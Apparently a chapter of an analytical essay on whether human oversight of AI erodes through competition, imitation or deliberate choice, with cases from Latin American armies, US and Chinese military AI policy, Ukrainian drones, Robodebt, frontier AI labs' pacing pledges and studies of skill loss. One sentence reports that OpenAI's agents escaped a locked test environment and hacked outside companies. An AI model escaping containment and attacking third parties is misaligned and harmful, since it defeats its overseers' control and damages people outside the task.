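Armies copy each other much more often than states disappear. *Neorealism, States, and the Modern Mass Army* (João Resende-Santos, 2007) tests Waltz's idea of emulation on Argentina, Brazil and Chile from about 1870 to 1930. Chile defeated Peru and Bolivia in the 1880s, but its leaders still felt threatened, so they hired a German officer, Emil Körner, and rebuilt the army on German lines. Argentina, which had border disputes with Chile, soon did the same. Brazil reformed later and brought in a French mission after France had helped win the First World War.

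No rival conquered any of the three, so selection among states can't explain their reforms. Resende-Santos argues that states copy whoever has been most successful in war, and do so faster when they feel more threatened. The timing of the reforms therefore looks like deliberate choice, but the choice of model looks more like imitation, because a German army suited to war with France was not obviously right for the Andes.

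In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz argued that an innovation is harder to copy the more it costs and the more an organisation has to change to use it. Few countries have adopted aircraft carriers because they require a great deal of money and a navy that can reorganise around them. Countries that can't adopt an innovation may instead look for an ally or a cheap countermeasure, which lets them survive without copying it.

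Horowitz compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), because it has many uses rather than being a particular weapon. Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of power*, argue that such general-purpose technologies may transform armed forces more than narrower inventions such as the aircraft carrier. Two armies can therefore both adopt AI but keep very different amounts of human oversight, since one might use it to order spare parts and the other to choose targets.

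This also makes human oversight hard to copy. Foreign observers can count an army's drones, but they usually can't tell whether an officer approved each strike. An army that overestimates how much its rival has delegated may delegate more than the rival has.

### Doubts about war as a teacher

Hendrik Spruyt, in *The Sovereign State and Its Competitors* (1994), disputed the common view that territorial states prevailed in Europe because they were better at war. In the late Middle Ages, these states competed with city-states such as Venice and leagues of trading towns such as the Hanseatic League, and both kinds of rival survived for centuries. Spruyt argued that kings could, among other advantages, standardise coins and measures and make commitments that bound their subjects. Rulers also preferred to deal with others like themselves. Some towns and princes copied the territorial state, and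 others joined one.

This is still partly a selection argument, but the selection came from trade and diplomacy as well as war. The equivalent for AI might be an alliance that accepts only members whose weapons can exchange data at machine speed. A state that insisted on human approval could then lose allies even if it had not been defeated in war.

In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), J. C. Sharman questions whether military superiority explains Europe's expansion between 1500 and 1800. The European forces in Asia and Africa were usually small, depended on local allies and often deferred to much stronger empires. The large armies that fought wars in Europe mostly stayed there. Sharman also doubts that states learn from war which methods work, because wars are rare and have many causes. He argues that states die too seldom for selection to correct their mistakes.

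His argument is particularly relevant to peacetime delegation. An insurer may learn within a year that its AI is losing money, but an army may have to wait decades for a comparable test. The army can run exercises, but the officers who design them may share the assumptions the exercises are supposed to test.

### Washington and Beijing

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, issued a strategy to make the US armed forces "AI-first". He wanted the military to have the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He also told his department to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't quite do what people intend. The White House had already argued in its *AI Action Plan* (2025) that the United States must adopt AI aggressively to remain the leading military power.

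Principals who argue this way are making a deliberate choice. US leaders were acting on what they expected rivals to do, and the country had not lost a war for lack of AI.

Chinese leaders also watch their rivals. In October 2025 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for faster development of forces that combine machinery, information networks and "intelligentisation", its term for the use of AI throughout warfare. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), Elsa Kania had already traced much of the Chinese military's early interest in AI to American defence programmes and to AlphaGo, the program that had beaten leading players of the board game Go. Some of the strategists she studied expected combat to become too fast for human minds to follow.

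So each country can point to the other as a reason to hurry. An analyst can ask officials, as with the insurers' directors, whether they would keep human approval if they were certain their rival would keep it too.

The answer may depend on which decision is being delegated. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country has much to gain from being the only one to delegate that decision, so the promise is fairly believable. But a ship defending itself against incoming missiles may have only seconds to respond, so its commander would want automatic defences even if people made all of the enemy's launch decisions.

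Armies also delegate to AI partly because they imitate business. According to a Carnegie Endowment (2025) analysis, the military pursuit of digital efficiency "apes" the way private companies respond to fierce market competition. The analysis also warns about systems that act on faulty data. In peacetime, an army that copies a bad business practice can keep its budget, without the risk of losing customers that a company would face.

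### A supplier that asked for limits

The Next Web reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) that Anthropic wanted assurances that the US government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions on its use of the models, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

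Anthropic challenged this in court. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The ruling still stood in mid-November, when Anthropic was seeking a rehearing by the full court.

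The dispute was about who may set limits, and a government can reject a supplier's limits while keeping its own. A 2023 Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons required commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Pentagon's rejection of the supplier's limits therefore does not prove that it had decided to remove people from any particular decision. But the rejection did remove an outside check that would have remained if the Pentagon later relaxed its own rules.

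The Pentagon was also deliberately selecting among its suppliers. If it consistently prefers AI companies that set no limits, those companies will win a larger share of military work, even if no company changes its policy. A new government could reverse this with different contract terms if companies with stricter policies were still willing to bid.

### Ukraine, where results arrive within weeks

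Selection can work much faster on a battlefield. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, and a drone that loses its link near the target usually misses. Some drones therefore carry software that locks on to a target the pilot has chosen and steers the final approach without the pilot. Kateryna Bondar, in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), reported that autonomous navigation can raise the share of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent.

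Ukraine has also made the supply of weapons depend on results. Under its Army of Drones bonus scheme, units earn points for strikes confirmed on video, and can spend the points on drones and other equipment in an online market called Brave1. Successful units therefore receive more equipment, and their methods account for a growing share of the fighting through selection.

Suppose that commanders distributed all drones each month in proportion to the previous month's hits, and that 90 per cent of drones initially went to units without the software. If those units hit their targets 15 per cent of the time and the others 75 per cent, the first group's share of drones would change as follows:

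| Month | Share of drones going to units without the software |
|---|---|
| Start | 90% |
| 1 | 64% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 7% |

The real scheme works more slowly because units get drones from other sources too. It also allows copying, since a unit flying the older drones can spend its points on better ones.

However, strong selection for drones that resist jamming does not necessarily reduce human control. Russian and Ukrainian units have also adopted drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable. Radio jamming can't break this connection, so the pilot stays in control until impact. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag or snap, but it solves much the same problem as the software. The price and quality of cable therefore partly determine whether human oversight continues on this battlefield.

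A pilot may still choose the target before the software takes over the steering, so an analyst should record who chooses targets separately from who steers. If software that also picks targets produced many more confirmed hits, the bonus scheme would favour it too, unless officials deducted points for hitting the wrong people.

Armies outside the war in Ukraine can copy what works there. In July 2025 Hegseth ordered the US military to buy and train with large numbers of small drones, noting that adversaries were producing millions of them a year. American units had not gone through the losses that shaped drone tactics in Ukraine, so this was a deliberate choice prompted by selection in that war.

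### Agencies without competitors

A welfare office has no rival that can take over its claimants, so it doesn't lose them by working slowly. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman found that 148 of 175 US federal organisations that existed in 1923 were still there fifty years later. That is a loss of about 0.3 per cent a year, even lower than the rate for states before 1945.

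David Lewis objected in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) that agencies are less secure than this. He found that 62 per cent of the US agencies created after 1946 had been terminated by 1997, and that changes in political control made termination more likely. But when politicians close an agency because they oppose its purpose, its efficiency may have little effect on their decision. The Trump administration dismantled the US Agency for International Development in 2025 even though no competing agency had beaten it at delivering aid, and automation would probably not have saved it.

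Budgets are a more likely reason for agencies to automate. From 2015, Australia's government used a scheme known as Robodebt to recover welfare payments, and ministers expected large savings from it. Software compared the income people reported each fortnight with an average of their yearly income from tax records. For people with irregular work, this could produce a debt that didn't exist. Staff had previously checked about 20,000 discrepancies a year by hand, while the automated scheme handled up to 20,000 a week.

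The scheme was unlawful, and after a court challenge the government abandoned it and repaid the money. A royal commission condemned it in 2023. The software did simple arithmetic and was far less advanced than today's AI, but the government had cut human checks to save money, a reason that would apply equally to AI. The welfare agency survived under a new name, so the evidence points to a deliberate decision that was reversed under legal pressure.

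Imitation is a second explanation. Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983) that organisations can grow alike without becoming more efficient. They may follow orders from a body they depend on, copy others when they are unsure what works, or hire people with the same professional training. An agency head who buys the AI system that neighbouring agencies use can defend the purchase if the system fails, just as Alchian's managers could defend copying a successful firm.

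A central order can change how a whole government uses AI at once. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to speed up their use of AI, and it could also tell them all to stop. The office also required human oversight of "high-impact" uses, which can include decisions about benefits.

Elections can push governments toward delegating work to AI or away from it. Voters notice long waits and high taxes, so a minister has a reason to promise faster service with fewer staff. Voters may also punish mistakes, but only if they hear about them. In January 2021 the Dutch government resigned over a scandal in which the tax authority had falsely accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm. Two months later the prime minister's party came first in the election, and both he and the tax authority remained in place.

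### Matching the mechanism to the level

| Level | Most likely mechanism | How fast oversight could fall | Evidence that would change this judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battlefield tactics | Selection through losses and supplies, together with rapid copying | Weeks or months | Units keep their supplies and methods whatever their results |
| Armed forces | Deliberate choice in response to threats, and imitation of recent winners | Months for orders, years for reorganisation | Delegation rises mainly because armies that kept human oversight collapse |
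| States | Socialization, with selection as a distant threat | Selection alone would take centuries at past rates | States that keep human oversight lose wars or allies because of it |
| Public agencies | Budget decisions, orders from above and imitation | As fast as a government can issue an order or buy software | Legislatures regularly close agencies because they automate too little |

Selection could become more important for states in two ways. If conquest became common again, buffer states with slow human approval might fall first, although Fazal's findings suggest that many buffer states would be in danger however they ran their armies. AI might also make an attacker so much faster that a single war could be decisive. Because there are only a few great powers, losing one would change the balance far more than the closure of one insurer among hundreds. The average rate of state death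 is a poor guide to such an event, and governments may reasonably prepare for it even though they can't estimate its likelihood from the historical record.

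## Apply the test to AI developers that hand research to AI

Only a handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, can train the most capable AI systems. They compete for customers, capital and researchers, and each uses its current AI to help build the next one. If an AI designed and trained its successor without human guidance, that would be *recursive self-improvement*. With so few companies, one company's decision can change how the whole industry works, so an analyst has to study each company individually instead of relying on averages.

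### How much research AI does

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's AI agents completed 46 per cent of their research tasks without help in October, up from 23 per cent in March. These figures cover tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Results varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents were good at monitoring training runs but failed three quarters of the time at complex code for inference (running a finished model for users).

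AI generates 75 per cent of new code at Google, according to The Decoder, and human developers then review it. The figure was 25 per cent in October 2024. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025.

Like the surveys of AI use in other industries, these figures measure delegation better than oversight. OpenAI's 46 per cent is a success rate on tasks that researchers chose to hand over, and a researcher may still check the result.

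A laboratory without rivals would probably use such agents too, because they save time. Rivalry is more likely to explain how fast laboratories hand over research and whether they wait until people can check it. The increase at OpenAI happened within one company, so it did not come from one laboratory displacing another.

### Leaders who ask for rules

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A week later, employees of the leading laboratories published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. More than 1,200 people signed it, including senior executives (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI responded that the world may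 at some point need to pace AI development (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he warned that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom and called on developers to improve their models more slowly. Within nine hours, the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Later that month they signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

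Several leaders spoke out again on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside laboratories. The law would also make a laboratory wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Amodei's reason for wanting a law: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it."

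On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. A laboratory would have to prove its safeguards before crossing each limit. Faisal (2026) adds in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve. Altman and Brockman don't want to end competition. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they credit it with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power.

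One would expect these statements from principals making a deliberate choice, since the leaders are in effect saying they would slow down if they were certain their rivals would too. Amodei's demand for a law suggests he doesn't think promises are enough, just as they aren't in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Whether the rules would protect the leaders

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to keep out smaller ones. He argues that a big laboratory with a single family of models can afford the fixed costs of compliance, but the plan would not work for the many small, custom models that businesses use.

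Others had already questioned the laboratories' motives. In September, Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, as saying that technology companies often say one thing and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require.

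Even if Sacks is right, the laboratories are choosing deliberately, since a company that seeks protective rules is also anticipating its rivals. But his objection weakens their statements as evidence that they would slow down if others did. They might welcome audits that burden newcomers and then keep racing each other.

An analyst can judge each proposal by which companies it would burden most. An audit may cost a start-up a larger share of its revenue than it would cost OpenAI. The 60- to 90-day wait would mostly affect laboratories that use their own frontier models for research, so it would be a poor way to exclude small competitors. A leader could still benefit if the wait stopped a close rival from catching up.

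### What investors, recruits and customers reward

Selection can explain the loss of oversight only if cautious laboratories lose capital, researchers or customers to faster ones. There is little sign of this so far.

Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, and that its shares began trading on 19 November. Amodei, its chief executive, had publicly called for a slowdown two months earlier. Investors were evidently willing to fund a company whose chief executive wanted to slow the AI race, but they were also buying shares in one of the companies leading it.

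Researchers move between laboratories. *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts* (Kahn, 2026) describes departures that cast doubt on the company's ability to stay at the forefront. These departures would be selection against caution only if people left because Google DeepMind was too careful.

Amodei says that recruits can also reward caution. Many join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and it works largely through imitation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates may praise the practice because they think it will help them get the job.

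Customers seem to care a great deal about what a model can do. The Decoder cites a report that even some Google DeepMind employees use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and says that a Google team is working to catch up. Anthropic's success has therefore changed what a rival does without driving it out of business.

### Safety commitments that depend on rivals

AI labs' safety policies contain more direct evidence of competitive pressure. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards its models need. In April 2025, the company added that it might "adjust" these safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections (*OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI*, 2025).

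Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a similar exception. The company said it might lower its safeguards if another developer went ahead without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the overall risk. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to stop training more capable models if it couldn't guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind describes its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and says they would protect society only if all relevant developers adopted similar ones.

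All three companies therefore tied their safeguards to what others do. But they wrote these conditions themselves, and none had gone out of business for being too careful. In a Price decomposition, the weaker commitments would count as change inside existing firms.

The conditions also make it easy for laboratories to abandon safeguards one after another. If one laboratory drops a safeguard, the others have a stated reason to drop it too. As in the earlier coordination example, they might all prefer to restore it together even though none wants to restore it first.

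### Two laboratories that slowed down

Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that in September Sacks told the laboratories to slow down without asking for anything in return. Two of them have briefly slowed down on their own.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI's largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, were still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cited early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity risk. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, so the pause gave customers little immediate reason to leave.

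Anthropic has delayed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks. Amodei called this a substantial delay because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. He added that they are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Six weeks would use up 12 to 23 per cent of such a lead.

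It is too early to tell whether Anthropic will lose ground, because its next model would not have been ready by now anyway. Its share offering can't settle the question either, because trading began 11 days before Amodei announced the delay. As a rough calculation, suppose that a tenth of Anthropic's customers reconsider their supplier each month, and that all who do so during a six-week gap leave. Anthropic would lose about 14 per cent of its customers, which would hurt but would not put it out of business. Repeated delays could drive away far more customers.

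*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. The time lost depends on how much the new model would speed up research. If it would make research 20 per cent faster, the laboratory could have done those 14 days of work in 11.7 days, so it loses 2.3 days.

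| Research speed with the new model | Time lost to a 14-day wait | Time lost to a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2.3 days | 15 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 45 days |
| Four times as fast | 10.5 days | 67.5 days |

As AI becomes more useful for research, a laboratory that waits alone gives up more. Anthropic may therefore be able to sustain its experiment now but find it hard to continue later. A law that made every laboratory wait would remove most of the disadvantage among the companies it covered, but they would still be at a disadvantage against foreign rivals.

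### The diagnosis

The best explanation for most of the growth in AI research done by AI in 2026 is deliberate choice, along with some imitation of laboratories that have better tools. The growth happened inside laboratories that revise their policies every few months, and none of the leading ones has closed. Their leaders also say they would act differently if other laboratories had to do the same.

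Two laboratories slowed down alone, which is hard to reconcile with a strict prisoner's dilemma, where racing at full speed is always best. Their choice fits better if speed is a matter of degree, as automation is in Falk and Tsoukalas's model. A laboratory may slow down by a few weeks out of self-interest, because it would suffer part of the damage from an accident. It would slow down more if its rivals also slowed down.

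This diagnosis is less certain for the coming years. If each model greatly speeds up work on the next, a small lead could grow until other laboratories can't catch up, much as LIFFE's loss of trading suddenly accelerated. OpenAI's research still needs people, which suggests that this has not happened yet. The diagnosis would need revisiting if a laboratory that slows down falls further behind with each new model.

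### When only those willing to race remain leaders

The leaders' statements are also limited because they come only from people who still run leading laboratories. Amodei recalls asking himself whether to work in AI at all, and someone who decided against it would not be running Anthropic today.

Suppose ten people had the chance to lead an AI laboratory in 2016, and five of them would have refused to build a system they couldn't control. Some of those five never start, and the others fall behind and lose their investors. Ten years later, an interviewer finds only the other five, who all chose freely to race and can explain why. Their explanations may be honest, but selection determined which leaders were left to interview.

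This is a mixed case, in which leaders make deliberate choices but competition selects the leaders. Those leaders may care about safety. Amodei thinks a laboratory has more influence on others' safety practices when it is ahead, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's attempt to lead encourages others to race. A cautious leader who follows Amodei's strategy has to keep pace with competitors to retain that influence.

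Selection can also happen inside a company. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid. Most of the staff threatened to leave, he returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. The board did not say it had acted to slow AI development, so this is only weak evidence of selection for willingness to race, but it shows that staff can help decide who leads a company.

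An analyst can look for selection among leaders by applying the Price equation to people instead of firms. Suppose four of eight senior leaders would accept a long delay even if their rivals refused, and three years later only two would. If the same eight people are still in charge, two of them changed their minds, but if two cautious leaders were replaced because of their caution by people who wanted to race, the change came from selection. Demis Hassabis, for example, was Google DeepMind's chief executive in June and is now its chair, but this would count as selection only if his views on speed had contributed to the change.

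The most informative case would be a leader who slows down long enough to cost the laboratory a lot of money. If leaders are simply choosing, that person should be able to stay in charge and speed up again later. In the mixed case, investors or staff would force the leader out, or the laboratory would fall behind, and those still leading would keep racing without having changed their minds. A six-week delay is probably too short to show the difference. Amodei has written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. If it did stop, and shareholders then replaced him with someone who restarted training, that would be strong evidence for the mixed case.

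## Find out whether delegation can be reversed

Suppose every insurer has stopped checking claims, and a new liability law then makes human checks more profitable again. If the insurers dropped their checks by deliberate choice, their directors can work out from the law that checks now pay, and bring them back. Restoring the old payoffs therefore reverses the delegation, as long as switching costs little.

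Selection alone can't restore the checks, because x(1 − x) in the replicator equation is now zero. Unless an insurer changes its practice, checks can return only if someone founds an insurer that uses them or one that never gave them up is still in business.

A lone survivor would also need a long time to gain a large share of the market. If insurers with checks now grew 10 percentage points a year faster than the rest, they would take ln(99)/0.10 ≈ 46 years to go from 1 per cent of the market to half of it, or 22 years if they started from 10 per cent. A surviving human-run firm is therefore more useful as an example to copy, and as a place where people still know how to do the work, than as a future market leader.

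Birch's directors can read the law too. Even if market selection closed every insurer that had examiners, the remaining insurers could decide to hire some. But they may find nobody to hire, whether market selection or deliberate choice removed the checks.

The cost of rebuilding also makes a deliberate choice harder to undo. Suppose a new claims department would cost Birch £6 million and then earn it an extra £1 million a year. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, that income is worth £10 million if the law is permanent, so Birch should rebuild. If the directors expect a new government to repeal the law after five years, the income is worth only £3.8 million, and they won't rebuild. Klarna and Ford could bring people back fairly easily because experienced staff were still available.

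### Two models of getting stuck

*Hysteresis* means that a state persists after the conditions that produced it have been undone. Two models from late 2026 show how lost skill can cause it.

In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, each person has a skill between 0 and 1. People who work without AI earn an amount equal to their skill, which improves with practice. People who use AI earn a fixed benefit minus a penalty that grows as more people produce similar AI-assisted work. Their skill fades while they use it.

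The simplest version of the model treats everyone who works without AI as having the population's average skill. As the benefit of AI slowly rises, few people use it until the benefit reaches about 0.925, when most people switch to AI. If the benefit then falls, they keep using AI until the benefit drops to about 0.325. At any benefit between those two values, the population could be skilled and rarely use AI, or unskilled and nearly always use it.

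Averaging skill across people exaggerates this effect, because those who work without AI keep practising and so are more skilled than average and set a more attractive example. When the researchers tracked each person's skill separately and let skills adapt about as quickly as people changed their behaviour, the two thresholds moved to about 0.96 and 0.79.

In this model, more varied AI output makes delegation harder to reverse, because AI users whose work is less alike lose less when there are many of them and so have less reason to stop. In one example, the added variety lowers the second threshold from 0.79 to 0.65 and hardly changes the first.

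*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) starts from a model without the penalty for similar work. A population of experts, each with a skill of 1, adopts AI only if the benefit of AI exceeds 1, because the first AI user has to earn more than the experts do.

Returning to unaided work is harder. Suppose everyone relies on AI and one person stops using it. This holdout has no skill left and earns little at first, but improves with practice and may go back to AI at any time. Any colleague who copies the holdout also starts with almost no skill. The population returns to unaided work only if each holdout wins over more than one colleague, on average, before going back to AI. Lambiotte proves that this happens when the average skill of holdouts, over the time they hold out, is greater than the benefit of AI.

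The result depends on the ratio between how fast skills change and how often people change their behaviour. At a ratio of 0.4, the population returns to unaided work only if the benefit of AI falls below about 0.32. So if the benefit rises from 0.9 to 1.1 and everyone adopts AI, cutting it back to 0.9, or even to 0.5, does not reverse this.

If people relearn twice as fast, the threshold for returning rises to about 0.49. How fast skills fade does not affect this threshold, because the holdout starts with no skills either way. Faster fading does make it easier for a population to become dependent. With a benefit of 0.6, the tipping point is 71 per cent adoption if skills fade slowly and 48 per cent if they fade four times as fast.

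The adoption rate and the average skill together are not enough to predict whether people will return to working without AI. In Lambiotte's simulations, populations that matched on both could end with everyone using AI or nobody using it. In one set of simulations, a unit of skill contributed about three times as much to a return when it belonged to someone still working without AI as when it belonged to an AI user, whose skill was fading.

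### Temporary price cuts

A temporary drop in the price of AI can have lasting effects. Lambiotte simulated a population that made little use of AI when the benefit was 0.6, and in which people occasionally switched at random. The benefit then doubled to 1.2 for a while, as it might if suppliers cut prices to win customers, before returning to 0.6.

When the high benefit lasted for 15 rounds, every simulated population went back to working mostly without AI. After 16 rounds, 30 per cent stayed dependent on AI, and after 17 rounds all did. A round is the average time between one person's decisions about whether to use AI. If people reconsider weekly, and their skills adapt over about five weeks, a four-month price cut is enough to keep them dependent on AI after it ends.

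The timing could be very different elsewhere. If people reconsidered only once a year but still relearned in weeks, this model would produce no lock-in, because anyone who gave up AI would have time to recover their skill before reconsidering.

### Imitators and planners

Both models describe individuals who imitate each other, not firms that go out of business, and neither sets its parameters from real data. These individuals compare current earnings and don't consider what they could earn after a year of practice.

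A simple calculation suggests how much foresight would matter. Suppose a worker with no skill left can use AI for ever and earn b a year, or give it up and relearn. Let relearning close the gap to full skill at a rate λ, and let r be the rate at which the worker discounts future income. Giving up AI is worth λ/(r(λ + r)) and keeping it is worth b/r, so a worker who plans ahead gives it up if

b < λ/(λ + r)

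With a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, this gives the following thresholds:

| Time to recover about 63 per cent of the skill | Benefit of AI below which a planner returns |
|---|---|
| 5 weeks | 0.99 |
| 1 year | 0.91 |
| 5 years | 0.67 |
| 10 years | 0.50 |

If the skill takes only weeks to relearn, planners stop delegating almost as soon as AI is no longer better than an expert, whereas Lambiotte's imitators wait until AI's benefit has fallen to 0.32. Imitation causes most of the hysteresis in that case, and a firm that calculates would avoid it. If the skill takes years to relearn, planners also get stuck delegating.

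Employers also have reason to hesitate because the people they train may leave. If 15 per cent of trained staff left each year, the threshold for a skill with a five-year recovery time would fall from 0.67 to 0.44.

Closures would make delegation harder to reverse than either model suggests. A person who goes back to using AI keeps some of their skill for a while and may try working without AI again, but when a firm closes, its examiners find other work or retire, and nobody can copy the firm any longer.

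### Endoscopists who lost their AI

Some of the best evidence on whether routine use of AI erodes skill comes from colonoscopy. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a Polish study of specialists who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies. Their clinics introduced AI that flags adenomas, a type of precancerous growth in the bowel, but the doctors could use it only on some days. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of procedures in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4 per cent of the procedures they performed without it in the three months afterwards.

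Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats this as a signal that needs further testing, because the study covered only 19 doctors and compared two periods without a control group. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also cautioned in comments to Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the doctors may have missed more because they were busier, since the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived.

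*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial of what happens after doctors stop using AI. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
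|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing access to the AI than before getting it. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, and he and his colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may fade once doctors stop using AI altogether. The Polish doctors still had it on other days, so they may have been less attentive on the days without it.

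This is encouraging, but the Norwegian result is imprecise, and its range of uncertainty for the experienced doctors still includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent. AI also made no measurable difference to their results while they had it, so they may never have relied on it much. Both groups of doctors kept performing colonoscopies throughout, whereas an examiner whom Alder dismisses stops handling claims.

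### Accountants who had to start again

People who stop doing a task altogether can lose more. In *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) studied a Finnish IT company with almost 1,000 employees. For more than a decade, specialised software had handled the accounts for the company's fixed assets, such as buildings and equipment, with very little manual work. In 2015 the company replaced this software with a general accounting system that didn't automate those tasks.

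The accountants then had to calculate depreciation themselves, usually in a spreadsheet, and discovered they had forgotten how to do parts of the job. They had to relearn complex procedures during their normal work and thought they would probably make mistakes. The software was not AI, and the study relies on 18 interviews and did not measure skill. But the company had no reason to notice the loss while the software was running, so a board that believes its staff could take over from an AI may be wrong.

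*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes knowing facts from knowing how to do something. An accountant may remember what it means to write off an asset but not how to do it. Manuals preserve facts better than they preserve know-how. The paper argues that automating thinking tasks makes skill erosion worse.

### Rebuilding Fogbank

The United States once forgot how to make Fogbank, an essential material in the W76, a nuclear warhead that American submarines carry on Trident missiles. According to domain-b's *US forgets how to manufacture Trident missile warhead component* (2009), the government kept few records of how it had made Fogbank in the 1980s, the old plant was demolished in the 1990s, and many of the experienced staff retired.

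The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, later needed Fogbank to refurbish them. It knew it lacked the knowledge, people and facilities to make it, and sensibly planned to build a new plant early, practise in a small pilot plant in the meantime, and consider developing a substitute.

GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US government's audit office, describes what went wrong. The new plant started about a year late, partly because of an unrealistic construction schedule and disagreements over safety rules. NNSA did not use the pilot plant as planned, and it developed a substitute only late in the project. The first refurbished warhead arrived in September 2008, a year behind schedule. NNSA spent $69 million over budget on the production problems, so the full cost of recovering the skill was higher.

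NNSA eventually succeeded. It describes the new Fogbank as at least as good as the original in its own account, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation has published.

The government had deliberately closed the plant that made Fogbank. That was enough to make the decision expensive to reverse, even though no competitor had driven the makers out of business and no AI had replaced them. NNSA also had public money, and no rival could take over its warheads during the delay. An insurer like Birch would lack these advantages, and it could not reasonably ask its policyholders to wait a year while it worked out how to assess a claim.

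### Four things to measure

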